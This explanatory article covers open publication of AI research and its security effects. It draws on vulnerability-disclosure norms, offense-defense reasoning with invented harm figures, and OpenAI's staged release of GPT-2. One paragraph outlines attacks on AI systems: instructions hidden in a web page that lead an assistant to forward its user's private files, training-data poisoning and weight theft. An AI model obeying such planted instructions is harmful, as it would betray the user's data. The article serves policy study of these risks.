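# Open sharing of AI algorithms and capabilities, and its effect on security

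## What AI researchers share, and how computer security handles flaws

Open sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of publishing research results, methods, program code and often finished AI systems for anyone to use. It has been the norm in the field since at least the early 2000s. Someone who wants to use AI for fraud or to break into computers can therefore start from the same published work as everyone else. Researchers who defend open sharing often borrow an argument from computer security, where many experts hold that publishing a flaw gets it fixed and that secrecy mostly hides weakness. Whether this argument applies to AI depends on what an AI project shares and on what security researchers actually do when they find a flaw.

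### The layers of an AI project

A modern AI system is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In a process called "training", a computer adjusts the weights by working through huge amounts of text, images or other data. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and research groups together, lists research insights, data, model, code and user interface as parts of a project that a team can publish or withhold separately. A slightly finer division is useful because different people benefit from each part.

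The least a project can share is the news that something is possible. That news is useless to a beginner but can help a rival laboratory a good deal, because the laboratory already has the staff and computers and may only have lacked a reason to commit them to this approach. Partnership on AI warns that merely announcing a new capability (something a trained system can do) could be dangerous in some cases.

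The idea comes next, and it may fit in a sentence, such as "train a model to predict the next word, and make it far larger than anyone has before." Laboratories still gain most, though a university group can now try the idea at small scale. The detailed algorithm is the method written out so that others can follow it, including the model's structure, the order of the training steps and the settings that worked. It spares readers expensive failed attempts, so it is most useful to a rival laboratory or to skilled engineers with access to a lot of hardware.

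Published code lets people run the method a paper describes without having to program it themselves. This helps a competent programmer more than a good laboratory, because the laboratory could have written the code from the paper, while the programmer often could not, or not quickly. Partnership on AI sees much less potential for misuse in code that trains a model on one graphics processor, the type of chip that AI training relies on, than in code that spreads the work over hundreds. Published training data help those with computing power but no dataset of their own, typically smaller companies or university groups, and let outsiders check what the model learned from.

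Sharing a model's weights is a bigger step, because it gives a competent programmer the capability without the need to train the model. She can run the model on her own computers and modify it with a little more training, without going through the developer. A ready-made tool, such as a chat app, gives beginners the same capability. If the tool is a web service, the developer keeps some control and can, for example, limit how many requests each customer sends. The developer doesn't have this control over a tool that people download.

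GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how long an AI capability takes to spread. OpenAI described this text-writing model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model seven months later, but an equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. DeepMind may well have been heading there anyway, so the seven months don't reliably show how much the paper helped. Still, for well over a year, strong laboratories could have the capability while people without a laboratory had to wait for someone else to release weights.

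Sharing a detailed algorithm therefore mainly affects how fast the leading developers progress, while sharing weights and tools mainly affects how many people can use a capability, including people who mean harm. The division is not strict, since researchers also learn from weights and a well-funded criminal group could implement a detailed algorithm.

Many models that people call "open source" are more accurately "open-weight", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, because the developer has released the weights but not the training code or the data. Meta's Llama models are an example, and they also come with licence restrictions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems released with everything an outsider needs to reproduce them, including the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known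 definition of open-source software, requires less for AI. Its AI definition accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the data in place of the data itself, a choice that people in the field still dispute. These labels matter less than what a developer releases, since both the risks and the benefits depend on the particular combination of parts, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out.

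### Openness as the default

AI researchers share much of this by habit. They post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, on free servers, often with links to the code. The norm is to release results, methods and code unless someone gives a reason not to. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, noted that many leading conferences were moving towards open review and demanding that authors release code and datasets.

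AI researchers showed how strongly they felt about open publishing in 2018, after Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that would start in January 2019. A statement against the journal went online on 28 April, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich rallied support for it. Signers promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. Asian Scientist soon counted more than 1,600 signers, including Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) relayed a figure of about 3,000 by 15 May. The signers objected to journals that charge either authors or readers. In the statement, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), they said that adopting the journal as an outlet of record would be "a retrograde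 step".

In 2001 the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* had already resigned together and founded a free journal, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018). Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that virtually all outlets in the discipline were open by 2018. The editors of Nature's new journal answered that it could coexist with free outlets and would connect different fields. The dispute was about money and access to papers, and the pledge to boycott the journal did not commit anyone to release code, data or weights. Although the pledge is good evidence of a shared attitude, it is weak evidence that the signers would have published a dangerous system.

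The reasons researchers give for openness are mostly the usual ones for open science. Others can repeat an experiment and catch its errors. Newcomers can learn and take part without belonging to a rich institution. Work goes faster when each group builds on the last. Partnership on AI adds that openness about high-stakes work lets more people study how to reduce its harms, which bears directly on security. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that if research becomes closed, a few wealthy groups and nations may end up with disproportionate control over AI. People who doubt that society can keep up with faster progress see the added speed as a drawback rather than a benefit.

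Some motives for sharing are self-interested. Academics need publications to get jobs, and a company that gives away software on which others build can gain a strong position in the market. Secrecy can also be self-interested, and Partnership on AI worries about firms that protect their intellectual property in the name of responsibility. Researchers also share less than the ideal of openness calls for. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that papers often lack the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication. Partial release was thus common in AI long before anyone justified it by the danger of misuse.

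### How security researchers disclose a flaw

Security researchers have argued over the terms of publication for more than 25 years, and their rules are much more exact. The rules concern vulnerabilities, which are specific flaws in software or hardware that let an attacker do something the system should not allow, from reading a stranger's email to causing physical injury. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. A proof of concept demonstrates that a flaw is real and often stops well short of a usable attack. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw.

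Someone who finds a vulnerability can stay silent, tell everyone or tell the maker first. Full disclosure means telling everyone at once, including a proof of concept, and giving the maker less than a day's warning or none. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, supporters of full disclosure think that users deserve to know about defects in what they bought and can then demand a repair. CERT/CC, the oldest organisation that coordinates such reports, prefers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the public learns of the flaw after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC distinguishes a timetable that the two sides negotiate from one that the finder imposes, but "coordinated disclosure" now commonly covers both.

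The deadline makes the arrangement effective. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter limit would not help because a large organisation already finds 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that keeping flaws secret until a fix appears would not work, because frustrated finders would publish on their own to pressure the maker to act.

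Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reached a similar view from experience. For over a decade, its researchers had let software makers decide how quickly to fix flaws. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). This changed with a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the rule and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch.

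One objection is that those 95 publications helped attackers. Project Zero replied that its reports usually cover one flaw in a chain, and that any attacker able to build the rest of the chain could have found another way in. This argument depends on exploits being hard to build.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose many phone apps open images with "picload", an invented free software library. A researcher finds a flaw in it and follows the rule that Project Zero used from 2021 until November 2026. The library's maker has 90 days to fix the flaw. If it meets that deadline, the researcher publishes the details 30 days after the fix reaches users.

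| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | | The researcher notices that an image with a false size in its header makes picload overwrite memory it should not touch. She builds a proof of concept. |
| 4 March | 0 | She reports the flaw privately to picload's maintainers. The deadline is 2 June. |
| 13 April | 40 | The maintainers put a fix into picload's public source code. |
| 20 April | 47 | They release a new version. |
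| 11 May | 68 | A phone maker that builds picload into its phones sends the update to their owners. |
| 20 May | 77 | The researcher publishes her full report. |

Until 13 April, only the researcher and the maintainers know about the flaw, unless somebody else has found it too. From that day, anyone who compares the new code with the old can work out what was wrong, but the phones stay open to attack for another 28 days. This delay between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users is called the patch gap. Project Zero has long held that a public source patch usually amounts to disclosure, even if nobody marks it as a security fix. If the maintainers had done nothing, the report would have gone public on 2 June without a patch.

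In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero was dropping its 30-day grace period because attackers with language models can now turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately. Project Zero now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the fix arrives. For picload, that would be 2 June. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Under the 30-day limit, the picload details would appear on 3 April, ten days before the fix.

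The argument for such haste is that flaws no longer stay private for long, because if one model can find a bug, another probably can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for cutting the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organisations keep a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. Silvanovich does not claim that early publication is harmless. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps, partly because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. This position is more cautious than the team's older reply to its critics, and it is reasonable now that exploits are easier to build.

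### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

These habits rest on the maxim that there is no "security through obscurity". The authority usually cited for it is Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who in 1883 set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, the short secret values that its users can change. Designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. This is because users can replace a leaked key quickly, while replacing a leaked design means rebuilding the whole system.

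This is a rule about design, and a designer can follow it without publishing the design, though people often read it as a requirement to publish. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, treats publication as a separate decision and gives two conditions under which it is worthwhile. There must be a community of people able and willing to examine the design, and there must be others on the same side who build similar systems and can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions. Schneier could not think of any cipher developed in secret that had later been studied publicly without someone finding flaws in it. Missile guidance fails the second condition, because few friends could use the published algorithm and some enemies could. For the same reason, he wrote, the US National Security Agency historically kept its cryptography secret. Secrecy did not make the ciphers stronger,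 but publication would have given Cold War opponents the benefit of the agency's expertise.

The law professor Peter Swire developed a more general version in 2004, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He asked separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Secrecy protects poorly when attackers can probe a system easily and repeatedly, as they can with mass-market software, because they will learn its weaknesses anyway. It protects better when the first attack matters most. Disclosure helps most when defenders are numerous and scattered and nobody can reach them privately. The maxim is therefore sound for ciphers and much ordinary software, but it gives little guidance about an algorithm that opponents would want to use themselves.

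### Attacks made with AI and attacks on AI systems

"AI security" has two meanings, and openness affects both. One is security against attacks made with AI, where the model is the attacker's tool. A fraudster might use it to write convincing messages in a language he does not speak, or an intruder might use it to search a company's software for flaws. The model may be working exactly as its developer intended. The victim, such as a bank, a hospital or a private person, usually had no say in its release. Much of the same ability also helps defenders. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. An attacker with a comparable model can search the same products. Sharing changes how many people have such a model, how good it is, and whether anyone can refuse them service.

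There may be nobody to notify about attacks of this kind. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can patch.

In an attack on an AI system, the model is the target. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant reading it forwards its user's private files, plant false examples in a model's training data, or steal a company's weights. These cases look more like ordinary vulnerabilities, because a particular system is affected and its owner can try to repair it. Open weights help both sides, since outside researchers can examine the model closely and attackers can rehearse against a private copy. An attack on an AI system can also lead to attacks that use AI, because someone who steals a restricted model's weights can then use the model against other targets.

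## The argument that algorithms and capabilities differ from vulnerabilities

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. They saw clear benefits in openness and warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. But they pointed out that sharing every new algorithm and capability by default gives malicious people better tools.

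Speed was part of their concern. An attacker may struggle to pay for powerful computers or drones, but software and scientific findings are much easier to get. They wrote that many new AI algorithms are reproduced "in a matter of days or weeks". This leaves defenders little time to prepare after publication, and withholding the code may gain little time once the idea is public. They gave no count to support this general observation, which fits cheap algorithms better than expensive models such as GPT-3.

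Brundage and colleagues suggested three main ways to be less open in particular cases, mostly as questions for further research. One is a pre-publication risk assessment, in which a team asks what would happen if a capability became widely available and then decides how much to publish. The team could give only a vague description, add an outline of the program, or release everything with a tutorial. Each step lowers the skill and computing power that someone else needs to get the same result. Security researchers already make similar choices when they publish a proof of concept but not a finished exploit. Brundage and colleagues also imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until protections existed, while the researchers who wrote it kept the credit for being first.

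Under central access licensing, people use a capability through a service without receiving the underlying code. The provider can limit how fast each customer works, which makes mass fraud less profitable, and can ban misuse in its terms. Closed models work this way today. However, the arrangement also shuts out well-meaning researchers, and a determined user may be able to copy a model's abilities by sending it many questions. Some people at the Oxford workshop considered the resulting concentration of power a bigger threat than any other AI might bring.

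The remaining proposal was selective sharing. Trusted organisations would receive a hazardous capability if they met conditions such as good information security or a willingness to accept random inspections. The report's example is AI for hacking, which could help trusted organisations find vulnerabilities but would do harm if it spread widely.

These proposals draw heavily on computer security, and the report recommends adopting that field's best practices where they apply. Two years later, one of the report's authors, Allan Dafoe, questioned how far the comparison between AI and computer security holds.

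### What publication gives each side

AI researchers debating whether to release two text generators, GPT-2 and Grover, took many of their arguments from the older debate about software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders more than attackers, but deny that AI researchers can assume the same about their own work. Whether publishing a given finding helps defenders more depends on what new things it lets each side do.

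Swire's 2004 model was a forerunner of this approach. As Cybersecurity Wiki describes it, the model is a two-by-two table that sorts information by how much disclosure helps defenders and attackers. The open-source case for disclosure applies when information helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" applies when the reverse is true. Information that helps both a lot, such as what one police agency tells another about a suspect, needs careful sharing. Information that helps neither can be public.

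Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, took a similar approach to government secrecy after the attacks of September 2001. They argued that American officials tended to ask only whether information could help terrorists. Because much useful information could help them, Shapiro and Siegel thought it better to ask whether society can make more use of it than terrorists can. One of their cases is a system for checking the fingerprints of visitors to the United States. Two outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could defeat the system by degrading their prints. They also found that checking more fingers when the prints were poor would remedy this. The programme's managers had not asked anyone to look at the problem because they had never considered it.

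Shevlane and Dafoe apply this kind of reasoning to research and break each side's gain into factors. For attackers, the most important factor is often counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have had the knowledge even without publication. If they already have it or would soon discover it themselves, publishing it gives them little. Later debates about open-weight models use a related idea, marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

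It is also hard to measure whether attackers would have had a method without its publication. Swire compared the confidence of open-source advocates to a strong form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, in which share prices already reflect everything anyone knows. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, he thought these advocates were assuming that outsiders already know every relevant flaw, so that disclosing one cannot help an attacker. The blog objected that Swire himself made it sound too easy to estimate what attackers learn. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) raised a related objection to Swire's attempt to treat computers and physical buildings alike. He pointed out that people notice when a chair is missing but may not know whether someone hacked them today. Secret knowledge of an AI method is similarly hard to detect,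 because criminals who have it do not announce it.

Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. A paper on training enormous models is useless to a fraudster with one laptop, while a large intelligence agency may be able to do the research itself. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people between these extremes, who can use a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Sharing weights or a ready-made tool puts far more people in this zone than sharing a detailed algorithm does.

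Sufficiency is whether the usable knowledge in a publication is all that an attacker lacks, or whether the attacker also needs something else that is hard to get, such as data or equipment. Transferability is how well knowledge from harmless research serves a harmful purpose. A program that restores a patient's lost voice from old recordings needs almost no changes to imitate a stranger, while a method for sorting photographs of galaxies would need much more work to help anyone commit a crime.

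Publication can help defenders by bringing more people and money to the search for a protection. This helps little if no good protection exists, and if one does, somebody must still pay to spread it to everyone at risk. Publication can also embarrass those who would rather not pay into doing so. Shapiro and Siegel report that American power companies kept few spare transformers, although replacing a large one could take months. The industry and the government became serious about stockpiling them only after many articles had drawn attention to the danger.

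### A software flaw, a lock, a voice and a bomb

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast several kinds of knowledge to show how much defenders' ability to respond can vary. Publishing a flaw in a web browser brings it to the attention of people who know how to fix it. The developers usually need to change only a little code, and an automatic update then delivers the change to millions of computers at almost no cost per user.

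Disclosure can help attackers even in the case of software flaws, where the argument for openness is favourable. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that had been fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Counting attacks on particular flaws would not capture every long-term benefit of disclosure, such as makers writing safer code because they fear exposure. Still, the result supports telling the maker first rather than publishing everything at once.

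A mechanical lock is harder to fix. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could make the master key that opens all of them. In a master-keyed lock, the pins accept two depths of cut in most positions along the key, one for the ordinary key and one for the master. A tenant can copy her own key except at one position, and try other depths there until one opens the door, which gives her the master key's depth at that position. She then does the same at the next position.

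If the key has six positions and seven possible depths, she needs at most 36 trials, because she already knows one working depth at each position. Trying every possible key would take up to 117,649. A building's owner learns of the danger as soon as it is published, and can respond by changing the locks or giving up master keys. But the fix may take years to reach most buildings, because somebody has to visit every door.

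Voice cloning makes defense harder. A fraudster can call a company's finance department in the voice of its chief executive and ask for an urgent transfer. The attack exploits the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no developer can fix with an update. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before they pay, but each company has to adopt such a rule separately and persuade employees to follow it when the boss sounds impatient. Families who receive a call from a supposed grandchild need their own precautions.

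Brundage and colleagues had already used voice imitation as an example of research that might be too risky to publish in full. They recognised that security testers could also use it, by calling a company with a cloned voice to see whether its staff are fooled. They also noted that firms were already turning the technology into a product. This matters because criminals who can buy a capability don't need to read the paper.

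Uranium enrichment, which increases the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, is the extreme case. A cheaper method would help a state that wants a bomb. Inspectors might learn what equipment to look for, but knowing the method does not protect a city from the weapon. Few would argue that publishing it makes everyone safer because more people can then work on defences. The example shows that scientific openness has no general tendency to favour defence, and that the tendency in software depends on repairs being possible and easy. Shevlane and Dafoe do not claim that AI research is like uranium enrichment.

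### The argument as a sum

A simple sum makes the tradeoff easier to see, although Shevlane and Dafoe do not use one themselves. Let B be the yearly harm from attackers who would have the knowledge anyway. Let A be the yearly harm added by attackers who get it only from the publication. Finally, let d be the share of all this harm that defenders can prevent because of the publication. Without publication the harm is B. With publication it is A + B, reduced by the share d. The difference is

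change in harm = A − d × (A + B)

Publication reduces harm if d is larger than A / (A + B), meaning that it must enable defenders to stop a larger share of attacks than the share it adds. The more attackers already have the knowledge (counterfactual possession), the fewer new ones publication arms and the more existing harm it can help defenders prevent.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups want to exploit a flaw in a popular program, and each group that succeeds causes $1 million of damage a year. Forty of them would find the flaw without a published report. Half of the other 60 have the skill to use a report, and two thirds of those could build an attack from what it contains. Publication therefore enables 20 more groups to attack. It also creates a 90% chance of a fix that would not otherwise have come that year. The fix fully protects the 80% of users it reaches,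 so on average defenders prevent 72% of the harm. The calculation ignores the damage done before the fix arrives.

For voice cloning, suppose that only 5 of 100 groups would have had the capability anyway. Of the other 95, 60% can use the published work, and it is enough for two thirds of those, so publication gives the capability to another 38. The publicity has a 50% chance of producing a good verification routine. The routine stops 60% of frauds at companies that use it, but only 30% of companies do, so defenders prevent 9% of the harm on average. The last column of the table changes only the first assumption, supposing instead that voice cloning is already on sale and that 80 of the 100 groups would have it anyway.

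| Invented yearly figures | Patchable flaw | New voice cloning | Voice cloning already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without publication (B) | $40m | $5m | $80m |
| Harm from newly armed groups (A) | $20m | $38m | $8m |
| Share that defenders prevent (d) | 72% | 9% | 9% |
| Share needed for publication to reduce harm | 33% | 88% | 9% |
| Harm with publication | $16.8m | $39.1m | $80.1m |
| Change in harm | −$23.2m | +$34.1m | about zero |

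On these numbers, it is better to publish the flaw and withhold the new voice-cloning method, as Shevlane and Dafoe's argument would suggest. But the last column shows that publishing a capability without a patch is not always dangerous, because publication has little effect if most criminals can already get it. A decision about voice cloning in 2018 could reasonably differ from a decision about the same method several years later. The result also depends heavily on the quantity that Shostack, on his blog, considered so hard to estimate.

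### When the capability is finding flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe expect people to misuse AI mainly by exploiting social habits, such as trusting a voice or believing a video. This expectation accounts for much of their pessimism about defence. It fitted the AI systems that people worried about in 2019, but it is much less apt for a model that finds flaws in software. Attackers using such a model exploit ordinary vulnerabilities, which developers can usually patch.

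Releasing a model that finds vulnerabilities still differs from disclosing a single vulnerability, because after one flaw is patched, people can use the model to search other programs. Release therefore starts a contest between people searching for flaws to fix and people searching for flaws to exploit. Shapiro and Siegel studied a contest of this kind, in which a government and terrorists search for unknown weaknesses at the same time and released information changes how quickly each side finds them. They concluded that release is very likely to benefit society if its defenders can find and address weaknesses faster and more effectively than the terrorists can exploit them.

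Software developers have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before they release it, and no attacker can use a flaw that they remove at that stage. But attackers need only one flaw that the developers missed. They can also use flaws that the developers have since fixed, on any device that has not received the update.

Brundage and colleagues described how this might go wrong in a fictional scenario. Large companies and some parts of Western governments use AI to find flaws, and their systems become safer. A year or two later, criminal gangs adopt the same methods and build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fully updated computers mostly resist it, but it spreads through older phones, laptops and internet-connected household devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. The epidemic ends only after software makers send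 out a countermeasure that attacks infected machines and permanently disables millions of them. The scenario illustrates how a capability can help the defenders of some systems while leaving others worse off, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

By this sum, the same release can reduce harm to the users of one product and increase it for the users of another. Suppose that attackers with a secret flaw-finding model already cause $20 million of harm a year to the users of a browser, and that publishing the model adds another $40 million. If publication also lets the browser's developers prevent 90% of attacks, the yearly harm falls from $20 million to $6 million. A cheap home router might face the same attackers and potential losses, but have a maker that rarely issues updates. If publication makes only 10% of attacks on the router preventable, the yearly harm rises to $54 million.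 These figures are invented too, but the difference between the two products is realistic.

So the argument from software regains some of its force when the capability is finding software flaws. How fast defenders can produce a fix and get it to users then matters more than whether a fix is possible. This is a good reason to give defenders the capability first, as the 2018 report's proposal for selective sharing would do, so that they can fix flaws before more attackers can search for them.

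But whoever runs such a programme has to know which defenders to include. Shapiro and Siegel think that selective sharing works best when officials have already identified a weak target, because they can go straight to its owner. It works less well when nobody knows where the weaknesses are or who has the expertise to find them. Alaska's main telephone exchange, for instance, was in Seattle, and officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts told them. In software, finding every volunteer whose small library runs inside hospital equipment is much harder than listing the makers of the major browsers. A public release reaches these volunteers without anybody having to identify them, though it reaches attackers on the same day.

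### Whether "someone else will publish it" should count

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe call this possibility "counterfactual publication" and do not count it as part of counterfactual possession. They do count the chance that people outside the scientific community will discover the knowledge independently.

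The rule makes sense for a community choosing a norm for all its members. Suppose five laboratories are close to the same dangerous result. If each assumes the other four will publish, each concludes that its own paper makes no difference, and all five publish. Their predictions come true only because they all made them. If the five decided together, they would compare a world where the result is public with one where it is not, and none could use the others' publication as an excuse. Laboratories that want credit for being first also have a motive to make this excuse, which is a reason to distrust it.

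The reply is that laboratories often do not decide together. A company may have no influence over a competitor in another country, or over one that releases its models to win customers. If the competitor will publish in three months whatever the company does, the company can only delay the harm, so it shouldn't compare publication with permanent secrecy. Brundage and colleagues partly support this view. They doubted that limiting the spread of AI code could fully prevent malicious use, since not everyone would comply and well-funded groups could steal the code.

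Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. It is right to ignore what other publishers might do when a conference, a government or a group of laboratories is setting a rule that would bind those publishers too. It is misleading when one laboratory is estimating the effect of its own decision. Withholding may delay the laboratory's rivals too if they look to it for an example. Otherwise, its estimate should include the date they are likely to publish.

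Even if someone else will publish the same capability, the length of the delay matters. In the invented case of new voice cloning, publication added $34.1 million of harm a year. If a rival publishes three months later, withholding avoids about $8.5 million. If the delay is 23 months, the time it took open weights to match GPT-3, withholding avoids about $65 million. Defenders could reduce the harm further by using the time to prepare. To justify publication by saying "someone else will publish it", a laboratory should therefore be able to say who and roughly when.

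Delay can also do harm when criminals already have a capability and publication would help defenders, because every month of secrecy prolongs the damage. If a rival is likely to publish soon, withholding does less harm, but the laboratory still has no reason to wait.

### The limits of the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only how publication affects security. Their comparison leaves out other benefits. For example, a voice-cloning method may restore speech to people who have lost it, and publishing it has the usual benefits of open science. A method that increases fraud might still be worth publishing if its medical value is large enough.

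The framework also leaves out the effect of openness on the pace of AI progress, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had analysed separately. A paper on a more efficient way to train models might not help criminals directly, but it could lead to the earlier development of models that do. Because the framework is based on how people can misuse the finding itself, it can miss harm that arrives several steps later.

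They tentatively think that publishing AI research favours defence less than disclosing software vulnerabilities does, and they expect the balance to differ between scientific fields. They therefore advise AI researchers to learn from several neighbouring fields, not just computer security, before settling on their own rules. The framework alone cannot supply those rules, because the right rules depend on facts about particular attackers and defenders that a laboratory often lacks when it has to decide.

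## GPT-2, 2019: a text generator released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening line, it could continue a news story or an essay for a page or more. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, OpenAI got a reasonable sample only about half the time, and some samples described fires burning under water.

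OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might abuse a model like GPT-2, such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, or automating abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI therefore published a paper on the method, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

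OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", another name in computer security for coordinated disclosure. The comparison was loose, because no software patch could stop readers from trusting fluent text. The method was also public from the first day and simple, since GPT-2 was largely a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier GPT. Withholding the large model most affected people who could have run it but not trained it. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

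### From February to November

In May OpenAI adopted a policy of staged release, which meant publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and studying the effects after each one.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Also shared | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper, code for generating text | Larger weights, training code, dataset |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the dataset; the two largest models, with partners only | Weights of the two largest models, for everyone else |
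| August | 774 million | Technical report, standard legal agreement for sharing models | Weights of the largest model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text | Full dataset |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI thought the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one. It released this version in May partly because it believed that many groups could train a similar model. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after someone had modified the model.

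For a while, other developers also held back. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet in August nobody had publicly released a full-size model. So when one developer withholds a model, others do not always publish at once. But developers stopped holding back within weeks, and by November models larger than GPT-2 were available. OpenAI still completed its plan, to give the field an example of a full staged release. Synced (2019) reported the final step the same day.

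### What OpenAI learned while it waited

Readers found the text fairly convincing. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a real propagandist would, so the figure does not describe the model's unaided output. A later Cornell survey compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. This was a sensible use of staging, because the company could estimate the marginal risk of each release from the one before. But credibility is only part of the risk, since a larger model might also produce usable text more often, which would save a spammer work even if the best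 samples looked no better.

GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 articles on a website, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 machine-written articles but also 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five of the flagged articles would be by humans. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and 10 human-written ones. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and it warned that releasing the detector would help some people evade it.

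The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, which gave them models that could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the full model had not been public for most of the period and, if detectors are unreliable, a lot of machine-written spam could pass unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

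### The case for publishing at once

Many prominent researchers criticised the February decision. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) appeared the next day and made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop did not account for how easy faking had become and how much people now relied on social media for the truth.

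*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, made the most developed case for openness. The team built Grover, a model with the same design as GPT-2 and a largest version of equal size, but trained it on news articles. Given a headline, a date and a news site, Grover would write a matching article. The team had people rate 100 articles of each kind. Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored below the real articles, but when it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

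Grover was also the best detector of its own writing. After training on 5,000 of its articles, it could tell its writing from human writing with 92% accuracy, while the best other detector reached 73%. A generator's small errors build up as the text gets longer, and a detector based on a similar model is good at detecting them. Zellers and his colleagues concluded that defenders need access to strong generators.

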